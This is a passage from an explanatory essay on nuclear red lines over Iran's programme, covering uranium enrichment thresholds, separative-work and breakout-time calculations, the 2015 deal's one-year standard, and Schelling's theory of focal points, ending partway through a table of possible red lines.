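# Nuclear red lines as shared markers: enrichment levels, breakout time, and what AI progress lacks

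## What 20, 60 and 90 percent mean, and what a focal point is

In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that a government states in advance, with the understanding that crossing it will bring punishment or an attack. For two decades, the governments that argued over Iran's nuclear programme mostly used numbers for their red lines, either uranium enrichment levels of 20, 60 or 90 percent or the weeks Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb (its "breakout time"). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a diagram of a bomb at the United Nations in 2012. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A newer debate, about whether states might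 one day attack each other's artificial intelligence projects, has no such agreed numbers.

To understand why an enrichment percentage can matter so much, readers need to know what it measures and how much of its importance comes from physics.

### The enrichment scale

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (isotope) of the element and the one that readily sustains a chain reaction. The enrichment level of uranium is the percentage of it that is uranium-235.

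Raising that percentage means removing uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants sort them by weight. Operators first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains. They then feed the gas into centrifuges, which spin at 50,000 to 70,000 rotations per minute, according to The Independent. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, while the uranium-235 stays nearer the middle. Each pass separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators repeat the process many times.

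Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the low end of the scale. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant could keep all 7, it would have to remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent, leaving 7 in 140. Removing another 105 gives 20 percent, or 7 in 35. At 60 percent the count is 7 in about 12, and at 90 percent it is 7 in about 8, so going from 60 to 90 percent removes only about four of the original thousand atoms. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and engineers measure effort in separative work units rather than by counting atoms, but the pattern is the same. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) puts 70 percent of the effort below 5 percent enrichment.

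| Enrichment level | Atoms left from 1,000 (7 of them uranium-235) | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 1,000 | Some power reactors, such as Canada's Candu design |
| 3.5 to 5 percent | 200 to 140 | Most power reactors |
| Just under 20 percent | 35 | Research reactors, many planned advanced reactors |
| 60 percent | 12 | Few civilian uses |
| 90 percent and above | 8 | Weapons, some naval reactors, some research reactors |

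The uses of enriched uranium cluster around certain enrichment levels, which already makes some numbers more noticeable than others. The uses also overlap more than the political argument over Iran suggests. The US Department of Energy lists weapons, naval propulsion and some research reactors as the main uses of uranium enriched above 20 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes that some research reactors run on 90 percent fuel to produce medical isotopes.

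### Where the three numbers came from

The 20 percent line is the oldest, and it began as an export rule. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, by Brown and Glaser, traces it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had just offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and a government directive required that fuel for research reactors abroad be of "less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially defined weapons grade, so Hafstad had to work out a definition.

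Hafstad considered uranium enriched up to 10 percent safe in any quantity. He wrote that a weapon made from 20 percent material would "require the utmost ingenuity". Reactors in the United States ran on 93 percent fuel. A foreign reactor using 20 percent fuel would need about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than its American counterpart, which Hafstad didn't think was a great sacrifice. So 20 percent was a compromise between reactor performance and the risk of a bomb, and it came with a cap on the total amount that any one country could hold.

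The condition did not last, because customers wanted larger reactors than Hafstad had expected, and a single one could strain the cap. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20 percent limit too and began exporting weapons-grade fuel. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium (the term for anything at 20 percent or more) to research reactors abroad. Alarm about the spread of weapons then led to an American programme to develop low-enriched replacement fuels. This restored the 20 percent limit, which is still used today, but not the cap that had been the other half of the 1954 compromise.

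The 20 percent limit does have some technical support. Very highly enriched research reactor fuel is itself bomb material, but less enriched fuel builds up more plutonium, which is also bomb material. In *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, Glaser (2006) estimated both risks across a range of enrichment levels. He found the limit just below 20 percent useful and challenged a trend towards new reactors fuelled at 20 to 50 percent. This is a good reason to set a limit near 20 percent, but not a reason to think that uranium behaves differently at 21 percent than at 19.

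Experts still disagree about how far below 20 percent enrichment the danger extends. In 2024, scientists argued in the journal *Science* that high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel enriched to as much as 20 percent for a new generation of small reactors, could be used directly in a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) sets out their case. The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal. According to the NNSA, the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, both sides wanted the US government to evaluate the risk. Neither position depends on the risk changing abruptly at exactly 20 percent.

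The 60 percent marker is much newer and does not appear in any rulebook. In April 2021 an explosion damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment site. Within days Abbas Araghchi, then a deputy foreign minister, announced that Iran would enrich to 60 percent, the highest level it had publicly acknowledged, according to USIP's Iran Primer. Araghchi said Iran needed the material for medical isotopes, but President Hassan Rouhani called the decision a direct response to the attack. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility* reports both explanations. Rouhani called the decision "the answer to your malice" in *Rouhani* (2021), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

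Rouhani's explanation fits the facts better. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, contrasted the new level with 20 percent, which Iran clearly needed for a civilian research reactor in Tehran. At 60 percent, Iran seemed to care more about showing it could make the material than about having it. If so, Iran introduced the 60 percent figure as a message, and its opponents later adopted it as a measure of how dangerous Iran had become.

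They did so with help from Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The Crisis Group quoted him calling 60 percent uranium "technically indistinguishable from weapon-grade material", and TRT World (2025) reported that he told journalists in June 2025 that it had "no medical or civilian use". According to the IAEA (2025), Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching uranium to this level when he addressed the agency's board in March 2025.

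Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, sets no ceiling on enrichment. He called "nearly weapons-grade" legally and technically unfounded, in Press TV's *Iran slams IAEA chief's 'political' remarks serving pretext to pressure Tehran* (2025). Gharibabadi has a point on the law, and Grossi conceded that enrichment as such is not forbidden. On the technical side, the atom count supports Grossi, though "indistinguishable" is too strong. A laboratory can easily tell 60 percent from 90, but uranium at 60 percent needs little further work to reach 90.

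People in the field commonly call uranium weapons-grade from about 90 percent enrichment, but that threshold is a convention. Weapons programmes have good reason to enrich that far, because a bomb needs less uranium at higher enrichment, but the amount needed falls smoothly, with no sharp drop at 90 percent. The IAEA classes all uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as "direct-use" material, which a state could in principle make into an explosive without further enrichment, so 60 and 90 percent fall in the same category.

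### One bomb's worth

The IAEA checks that states keep the promises in their safeguards agreements, but it does not set limits on enrichment. For most states, those agreements cover all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes the aim as providing credible assurance, though absolute assurance is not possible, and deterring violations through the risk of early detection. The limits on Iran's enrichment came from a separate agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the JCPOA).

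To plan inspections, the agency uses a threshold for how much missing material would matter, called the significant quantity. It is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent enrichment and about 27 kg at weapons grade. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, used the 27 kg figure in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

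A bomb could need less material than the IAEA's significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum. Moore (2025) explains this in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* and notes that the US Department of Energy works with a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA's is 8 kg. The IAEA has not adopted the lower figure because inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, at extra cost. Changing the number has also become a political matter among the agency's member states, which is one way a convention can last despite doubts about it.

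Under the same accounting, inspectors treat uranium differently once it reaches 20 percent enrichment, a threshold that people chose. The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 25 kg of uranium-235 at or above that level and 75 kg below it. A state with 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20 percent has 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. At 19.9 percent, the same 125 kg would contain almost as much uranium-235 but count as only a third of a significant quantity. The agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components also drops at 20 percent, from between 3 and 12 months to weeks or days, and inspectors plan their visits around that estimate.

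All of these numbers describe what a state could do, which affects the kind of attack they can support. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival who is about to strike, based on evidence such as missiles on their launchers or troops moving to the border. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability, perhaps years before the rival could use it, if the rival ever meant to. An enrichment level shows at most that a capability is getting closer, not that a strike is coming, so an attack that rests on enrichment alone is preventive, whatever the attacker calls it. As the capability gets closer, each month is a little worse than the last, so someone has to decide how close is too close.

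### Schelling's focal points

The American economist Thomas Schelling had a theory of how opponents come to agree on where "too far" begins, even when they cannot talk or do not trust what they hear. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) started from parlour puzzles. In one, two people have to meet in New York City, but they have not arranged a place or a time and cannot reach each other. There are thousands of possible answers and none is correct in itself, yet most of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

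They managed it because each looked for the place where the other would expect to meet. Schelling called such a place a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Prominence helps, but uniqueness may matter more, since a couple who lose each other in a department store cannot count on meeting at the lost-and-found if the store has several.

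Players can still solve these puzzles when they want different things. In one, two commanders on a map each want as much territory as possible, but both lose if their troops collide or leave a gap between them. Without communicating, each draws the line that his troops will occupy. On each side, 14 players drew it exactly along the river. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines, and of the 56 possible pairings of these players from opposite sides, only one avoided a clash. A road could also have served as a border, but the map had several roads and only one river.

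A river can also give a retreating army a place to stop. An army that falls back to the river can expect its enemy to expect a stand there. If it retreats a mile beyond, the enemy has no reason to think it will hold there rather than a mile further on. Schelling saw the same pattern in haggling. Someone who has demanded 60 percent can come down to 50 and hold there, but if he goes to 49, the other side will assume he will keep conceding, because there is no obvious next place to stop.

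Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, expressed the idea in modern game theory with a small game about ownership. Two people find something valuable, and each can claim it or defer. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. If only one claims, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both defer, neither gets anything. An outcome is stable if neither player would gain by changing course alone. There are two stable outcomes in which one player claims and the other defers, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. In a third stable outcome, each player claims at random with a probability of 90 percent. They then fight 81 percent of the time, and each gets zero on average.

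If both players know a rule, for example that whatever lies north of the river belongs to the northerner, then the northerner claims it, expecting the southerner to defer. The southerner defers, expecting the northerner to claim it, because fighting would turn a payoff of zero into a loss. A rule based on the next river or a line of latitude would have worked just as well. The line can be wholly arbitrary, and it is still in each player's interest to obey it as long as they expect the other to. In Schelling's words, "the authority is in the expectations themselves", not in the thing they have become attached to.

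### Limits of kind and limits of degree

Schelling was mainly interested in war, and in why some wars stay limited. In the Second World War the armies did not use poison gas against each other, though nobody had negotiated the details. He asked what other agreement they could have reached without communicating. Allowing gas only against soldiers, or only for defenders, might have made sense, but unlike "no gas", either rule raises further questions about how much, where and when.

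Schelling found several examples of focal points in the Korean War, which the United States and its allies fought against North Korea and China from 1950 to 1953. Water surrounded most of the battlefield, and a river marked most of the northern border. The thirty-eighth parallel, which had divided the country before the war, drew both sides towards a stalemate. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist". The United States used no atomic weapons. Schelling thought a ban on only large ones would have been far harder to coordinate on, because atomic weapons come in every size and no size stands out.

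These are limits of kind. Limits of degree, such as some gas, small bombs or a few miles over the border, are harder to hold, partly because violations are harder to spot. The other reason is that a party can go just a little past the limit. The other side can hardly justify a drastic response to such a small breach, but if it lets the breach go, both sides know it has no obvious place to make a stand later. Breaching a limit of kind is a clear break, after which the two sides may not find another limit in time, and fear of that helps keep them from crossing it.

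Schelling does not seem to have always followed his own advice. In a memo to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, he proposed that if nuclear weapons came into play, the United States should use them in small numbers, as signals of risk. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, contrasts this with the reply of Paul Nitze, a senior defence official of the period. Nitze warned that if the United States used 3 weapons, the other side might use 6, the United States would then use 12, and sooner or later someone would decide to strike first with everything. His example shows how a limit of degree can break down. Gavin also complains that Schelling and his circle often read history too simply, and the Korean case does call for some caution. Armies had crossed the thirty-eighth parallel in both directions before the fighting settled down near it, and it is easy to find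 something prominent about a place once a war has stopped there. The experiments are firmer evidence, although they were small and informal, and everyone in them wanted to agree on something, whereas a state under a red line may prefer to have no line at all.

Still, the parallel is the most useful of Schelling's examples here, because it is a number on a continuous scale rather than a physical feature like a river. The ground a mile north of it is much like the ground a mile south. Schelling allowed that such a line can serve as a marker, as a river does, when nothing more natural is available, if it stands out because of precedent or because it is a round number.

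It can also help if somebody names the focal point first. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, with different prizes for each, and one of them managed to propose R before the organiser cut off communication. The player who heard the proposal would get $2 for R and $5 for another letter. Eight out of nine people in that position chose R anyway. Schelling argued that objecting would have done little good, since denying a proposal mostly proves that you heard it, and that only a rival proposal can make the choice less clear.

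Governments came to treat a few uranium enrichment levels as if they were steps, though by this reasoning enrichment should be a poor basis for a red line. It varies continuously from 0.7 percent to the top of the scale, with no natural boundary, and a state can always go up by one percent more.

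## Measuring the distance: how breakout time is calculated

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb itself. Analysts estimate it from the size and enrichment level of the state's uranium stockpile and the capacity of its centrifuges. They need all three because enrichment level alone is a poor guide to how close a state is to a bomb. One gram of uranium enriched to 60 percent is far too little for a weapon, while a state with several tons enriched to 5 percent and a large enough plant could produce a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material within weeks.

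Analysts calculate breakout time by dividing the enrichment effort needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb by the effort the state's centrifuges can supply in a year.

### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium (the feed) and splits it into an enriched part (the product) and a depleted part (the waste, or "tails"). A class handout, MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), starts from the fact that all the uranium that goes in must come out again, and so must all the uranium-235:

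F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. The effort, or separative work, is then

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), and ln is the natural logarithm.

V, the "value function", measures how well sorted a kilogram of uranium is. An even mixture of the two isotopes has a value of zero. The value rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope, because nearly pure uranium-238 is as well sorted as nearly pure uranium-235. Separative work is the total value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the total value of what goes in. It is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one separative work unit (SWU).

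Physicists chose this odd-looking function because, measured this way, a given centrifuge does roughly the same amount of work in a year whether it is enriching natural uranium or 60 percent uranium. Analysts need that property to convert effort into time by simple division.

As an example, take one kilogram of 90 percent uranium made from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste. The two balance equations give a feed of 218.2 kg and 217.2 kg of waste. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is

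1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU

The product contributes less than 2 to this sum. Nearly all the effort goes into extracting a little more uranium-235 from a very large amount of waste, which is why the early stages of enrichment take so much work.

Repeating the calculation for the levels in between shows how much of the work is complete at each one.

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work done so far | Share of total |
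|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0 percent |
| 3.5 percent | 28 kg | 122 SWU | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 kg | 137 SWU | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 percent |

These shares assume an ideal plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste at every stage. A cruder calculation, which assumes that the later stages waste no uranium-235, gives 58 percent at 3.5 percent enrichment, 89 percent at 20 percent, and between 97 and 98 percent at 60 percent. The two methods give somewhat different shares at low enrichment but nearly the same shares at high enrichment.

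### From work to weeks

Producing 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, the amount implied by the IAEA's significant quantity, would take about 5,200 SWU at 193 SWU per kilogram. Heinonen, writing for the Washington Institute in 2015, rounded this to about 5,000. Iran then had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, and each supplied between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, they could supply 9,000 SWU a year and produce enough uranium for one bomb in six to seven months, compared with almost nine months at the lower rate.

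But Iran could start from its tons of uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent instead of natural uranium. More than half the enrichment work was already done, and Heinonen put the breakout time from that stock at three months. Iran had no 60 percent uranium in 2015. If it had, the same 9,000 old machines could in theory have enriched enough for a bomb in about five days.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, published a similar calculation after the strikes of June 2025. It assumed a secret plant with 3,132 of Iran's newer centrifuges and a total capacity of about 14,300 SWU a year, or 39 a day. The target was enough weapons-grade uranium for five bombs, at 20 kg each. A second estimate covered a plant half the size.

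| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still to do | Time with 3,132 machines | Time with 1,566 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 167 kg | 561 SWU | 15 days | 29 days |
| 5 percent uranium | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 305 days |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | 992 days |

Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the breakout time, but starting with natural uranium instead of uranium enriched to 60 percent multiplies it by more than thirty. A plant with 3,132 centrifuges would need about as much floor space as two ice hockey rinks. So a state with a stock of highly enriched uranium can manage with a small plant, which is easier to hide. These times start when the plant is ready to run, and Iran Watch did not estimate how long it would take to build.

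### The one-year standard

Breakout time began as an analyst's estimate, and the 2015 nuclear deal made it a target. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months when negotiators announced their framework that April. The deal was to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015), Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and one of the negotiators, said of the method, "What you really need is three numbers together." The deal would limit Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, out of about 19,000 installed. It would also cut the stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and cap enrichment at 3.67 percent. Moniz called the one-year breakout time "an absolute, unshakeable requirement", but said the negotiators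 could trade the number of centrifuges against the size of the stockpile to reach it.

Under the formula, the caps together give a breakout time of about one year. If each IR-1 does 0.8 SWU a year, the average Iran Watch takes from Iranian production data, 5,060 of them do about 4,050 SWU a year. The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas contains 203 kg of uranium, and enriching that much to 3.67 percent takes about 940 SWU. Subtracting this work already done from Heinonen's 5,000 SWU leaves about 4,060, almost exactly what the centrifuges can do in a year. If each machine managed a full 1 SWU a year, the remaining work would take less than ten months.

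Dropping any one cap would have shortened breakout time considerably. If the deal had limited the weight of the stockpile but not its enrichment level, Iran could have kept 203 kg of uranium at 20 percent and turned some of it into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about six weeks. If it had limited the enrichment level and the centrifuges but let Iran keep its 10,000 kg stockpile, breakout would have taken less than six months.

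The one-year figure was a policy choice rather than a result of the physics. Jon Wolfsthal, an official on Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that it was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes Wolfsthal, along with a State Department official who said in 2021 that the breakout timeline was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically" and had become "an important political yardstick" for judging the agreement. A year is also a round number, the kind Schelling expected people to settle on.

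Heinonen estimated how long a response would take. If Iran broke the limits openly, inspectors might notice within two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid the breach, the agency would depend on laboratory analysis of samples from the sites. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round at least another month. Heinonen thought this would leave governments only three or four months to act. On this view, whether a breakout time is long or short depends on how quickly others can detect the breakout and agree on a response.

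He also doubted that the deal would deliver a full year. Press reports at the time put the number of centrifuges at 6,500, which he calculated would allow breakout in about nine months from natural uranium, and less if some stockpile remained. The final deal allowed fewer centrifuges, but the official figure still assumed that Iran would leave in storage about 1,000 centrifuges of a newer model, the IR-2m. Few people outside government knew about this assumption. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, calculated Iran's breakout time as of January 2016, when the deal took effect. Breakout would take 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only its old IR-1s, and seven or eight months if it also reinstalled the IR-2ms.

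The US Department of Energy had assumed that the IR-2ms would stay in storage. Albright and Burkhard thought it more likely that a state racing for a bomb would use its best machines, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't. They write that officials privately admitted the assumption to one of them, but that supporters of the deal did not welcome public discussion of it. The Institute has long pressed for tougher treatment of Iran, but this objection does not depend on its politics.

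### Treating the year as a red line

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran announced it would stop observing some of the limits, and officials in Washington began to talk about the one-year breakout time as something Iran must not shorten.

John Bolton, the national security adviser, told journalists in Abu Dhabi that Iran had no reason to expand enrichment except as "part of an effort to reduce the breakout time to produce nuclear weapons". He called this a very serious issue but would not say how the United States would respond, AP reported. Brian Hook, the US envoy for Iran, said in June that Washington was watching closely so that Iran "doesn't get below the one year nuclear break-out time", according to RFE/RL (2019). The Crisis Group reported that the United States had threatened military action if breakout time fell significantly below a year.

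*Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019), written by two former US officials, described the one-year breakout time as the administration's "first real redline" for the nuclear programme. Brewer and Nephew accepted that a clear marker could be useful, since Iran had heard several versions of what Washington wanted, but they thought this one was a mistake.

They argued in part that crossing the line would not mean much. Iran was likely to add 30 to 50 kg a month to its stockpile, in full view of inspectors, so breakout time would shrink slowly while Iran bargained for sanctions relief. Before the deal, breakout time had been two or three months, and even then the United States had believed it could detect a rush to build a bomb and stop it by force. Iran had kept a much larger stockpile for years without being bombed, and might not realize that a smaller one had become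 a cause for war.

They also pointed out that the United States had already used most of its peaceful ways to punish Iran, so it would have to choose between force and backing down. And a line based on known plants did nothing about secret ones, which they considered the more likely route to a bomb.

Their most damaging objection is that Iran and the United States had no agreed way of calculating breakout time. A red line works only if the other side can tell when it is getting close. Iran could count its centrifuges and weigh its uranium, but it could not work out its breakout time from those figures alone, because the calculation also depended on what American analysts assumed about Iranian machines. If the calculation included the 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage, Iran's breakout time had been below one year since the day the deal took effect.

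Later events proved them right. Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran's breakout time was 3.8 months by late February 2020. The United States did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants in response. It did bomb them in June 2025, when the official estimate was already below a week.

### Why estimates differ

Analysts disagree about breakout time even when they start from the same IAEA reports, partly because they assume different amounts of uranium for one bomb. Iran Watch uses 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, Albright and Burkhard use 25 kg, and Heinonen used 27 kg. If the starting material is natural uranium, the difference between 20 and 27 kg alone raises the enrichment work from about 3,900 SWU to 5,200.

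Breakout estimates also depend on how well the centrifuges run. Inspectors have more than a decade of data on the IR-1, and the United States reportedly built a set of IR-1s to test its assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The newer machines have a much shorter public record. A 2013 Institute study considered a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2ms and assumed each machine produced either 3 or 5 SWU a year, because nobody outside Iran knew which was closer. Breakout would take 4.5 months at the lower figure and 2.2 months at the higher.

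The stockpile's exact enrichment level is also uncertain, because the IAEA reports it as "up to" a certain level. Iran Watch treats "up to 60 percent" as 54 percent, to be cautious. In February 2020 Iran had about 1,100 kg of usable low-enriched uranium gas, which could have been between 3.5 and 4.5 percent enriched. At 4.5 percent, 900 kg is enough for one bomb, and Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 3.1 months. At 3.5 percent, a bomb takes 1,250 kg, so Iran would have had to make up the difference with natural uranium, and the estimate rose to 4.6 months. The longer estimate also included about three weeks of set-up time, which the shorter one left out. The published figure of 3.8 months is the average of the two. Albright and Burkhard excluded another 400 kg of gas enriched to less than 2 percent, because Iran would have had to modify its plants to use it.

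Breakout time also depends on how much uranium-235 a plant leaves in its waste. A plant that leaves more does less work per kilogram of product, so it finishes sooner but uses more of its uranium stock. Using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute found that raising the share of uranium-235 in the waste from 0.3 to 0.4 percent lowers the work required, starting with natural uranium, to 170 SWU per kilogram of product.

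The effect is larger when the starting material is already highly enriched. The Princeton physicist Rob Goldston, in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into its 441 kg of 60 percent uranium and would need only 564 more to bring it to 90 percent. The formula gives 564 if the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235 and about 1,330 if the plant strips it to 0.3 percent, both small next to 55,330. But a single set of 175 IR-6 centrifuges would produce enough for a bomb every 25 days with the waste at 20 percent, and every 50 days with it at 0.3 percent. The faster method yields enough for nine bombs in total, and the slower one enough for ten.

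Most published estimates are deliberately worst cases. The simple formula assumes an ideal plant, and Albright and Burkhard warn that using it unadjusted makes breakout look much too quick for Iran's programme. They adjust for breakages and inefficiency, using computer simulations, but not for every delay that Iran's engineers have met. They call the result a "credible worst-case estimate" and say that it is not a best guess. This is a reasonable way to assess a danger when nobody can put probabilities on the alternatives. But reporting "no faster than three months" as "in three months" misleads the public by presenting a minimum as a forecast.

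### What the number leaves out

After producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to convert it from gas to metal, shape it, and fit it into a working device. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence estimated in 2015 that this would take about a year, and that Iran could do much of it while the centrifuges were running. A State Department official gave the same estimate in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that it would take "several months", without explaining why the figure had fallen. According to an Israeli assessment that leaked in 2020, Iran was six months from having enough material for a bomb and two years from having the bomb itself.

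Breakout time counts the time needed to produce the uranium for a bomb but not the time needed to build the device. In 2015 this omission hardly mattered. Under the deal, Iran would have needed a year to produce the uranium and about a year to build the device, working on both at once, so breakout time was a fair substitute for the time to a bomb. By March 2022 a State Department official was saying that Iran could produce the uranium in as little as one week. The device still took about a year, so shortening the breakout time further would have brought a finished bomb only days closer.

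Albright and Burkhard answer that building the device needs only small sites, which Iran could hide, and that some of the work might already be complete. Outsiders might learn nothing more until Iran tested a bomb. If so, enrichment is the last step that anyone can reliably watch, and governments have to stop a bomb there or risk not stopping it at all. This is a serious argument for watching the uranium closely, but it also supports early action against any state with a large enrichment plant, whatever that state intends. The Arms Control Association's report warns that a focus on breakout creates the impression that a state must be stopped before it has enough enriched uranium for one bomb, which governments may then use to justify a strike.

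The Arms Control Association also doubts that any state would break out to build a single bomb. One untested weapon is a weak deterrent, and a state that wanted several would need more uranium and more time, which would give others a better chance of catching it. Iran Watch's choice of five bombs, which was Iran's goal in its weapons programme before 2004, is more realistic in this respect.

### Breakout at zero

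On 1 June 2022 the Institute announced that Iran's breakout time had reached zero. *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) based this on an IAEA report that Iran had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That amount contains 25.9 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

Albright and Burkhard reached a breakout time of zero by changing what they measured. Two years earlier, they had defined breakout as the time needed to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Iran had none in June 2022, and they estimated that it would need "a few weeks" and a few sets of advanced centrifuges to produce it. Their new estimate counted 60 percent enriched uranium as bomb material in its own right. The IAEA's accounting gives some support for this, since it treats all highly enriched uranium as material a state could use directly. But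 Albright and Burkhard wrote that Iran could "be assured" of making a nuclear explosive from its stock, while the definition they cited makes the much weaker claim that the possibility "cannot be excluded".

The official American estimate of breakout time came close to zero but never reached it. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", compared with one week in March 2022. Between the Institute's announcement and May 2025, Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew from 43 kg to 409 kg. Breakout time had stopped tracking the danger, because it barely changed while the stockpile grew more than ninefold.

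Albright and Burkhard seem to have seen the problem, because the same report then counts bombs instead. It estimates that Iran could have enough material for two bombs within a month of starting, a third after a month and a half, a fourth after less than three months and a fifth after six. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, made a similar count for Iran Watch just before the June 2025 strikes, estimating that Iran might be able to enrich enough for five bombs in about a week and for eight in less than two weeks. Unlike breakout time, a count of bombs has no floor or ceiling, so it can keep registering change. But it has no obvious place to draw a line, since nothing distinguishes the sixth bomb's worth of material from the seventh.

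A breakout time near zero still means that if Iran decided to make weapons-grade uranium, other governments might not find out in time to stop it. By 2025 inspectors no longer had daily access to the main plants, so a breakout that took a week could happen between visits. But because breakout time stays near zero, governments can't use it to judge whether this month is more dangerous than the last. For that they need evidence about weapon-building and intentions, which is much harder to measure and to show in public. Nor does the red line deter Iran any longer, because Iran has already crossed it and has little reason to turn back. Anyone who wants to justify an attack can still cite it at any time.

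The strikes of June 2025 raised breakout time from its minimum, but nobody outside Iran can say by how much. Iran Watch estimates that Iran would need less than a month to fuel five bombs if it can recover most of its uranium and some of its centrifuges, and several years if it can recover little or nothing. US intelligence has shifted to estimating the time Iran would need to build a finished bomb. According to sources quoted in the Miami Herald, it estimated three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year after them.

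## Choosing and declaring the line: Netanyahu and Obama in 2012

In 2012 US President Barack Obama and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu each publicly said how far they would let Iran's nuclear programme go. Obama's limit was a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu's was the ability to make one soon, which he tied to an amount of enriched uranium that Iran could have had by the following summer. They chose different lines even though both had the same inspection reports and could do the same breakout calculations, so the choice did not follow from the numbers alone.

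### Where a line can go

A government that wants to keep another state from getting the bomb can draw its line in at least five places.

| The line | What speaks for it | How a state can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment at all | It is a limit of kind, and enrichment plants are large | Build a plant in secret, or insist on a legal right to enrich |
| No enrichment above a set level, such as 5 or 20 percent | Inspectors can measure the level precisely | Go slightly over, or pile up uranium just below |
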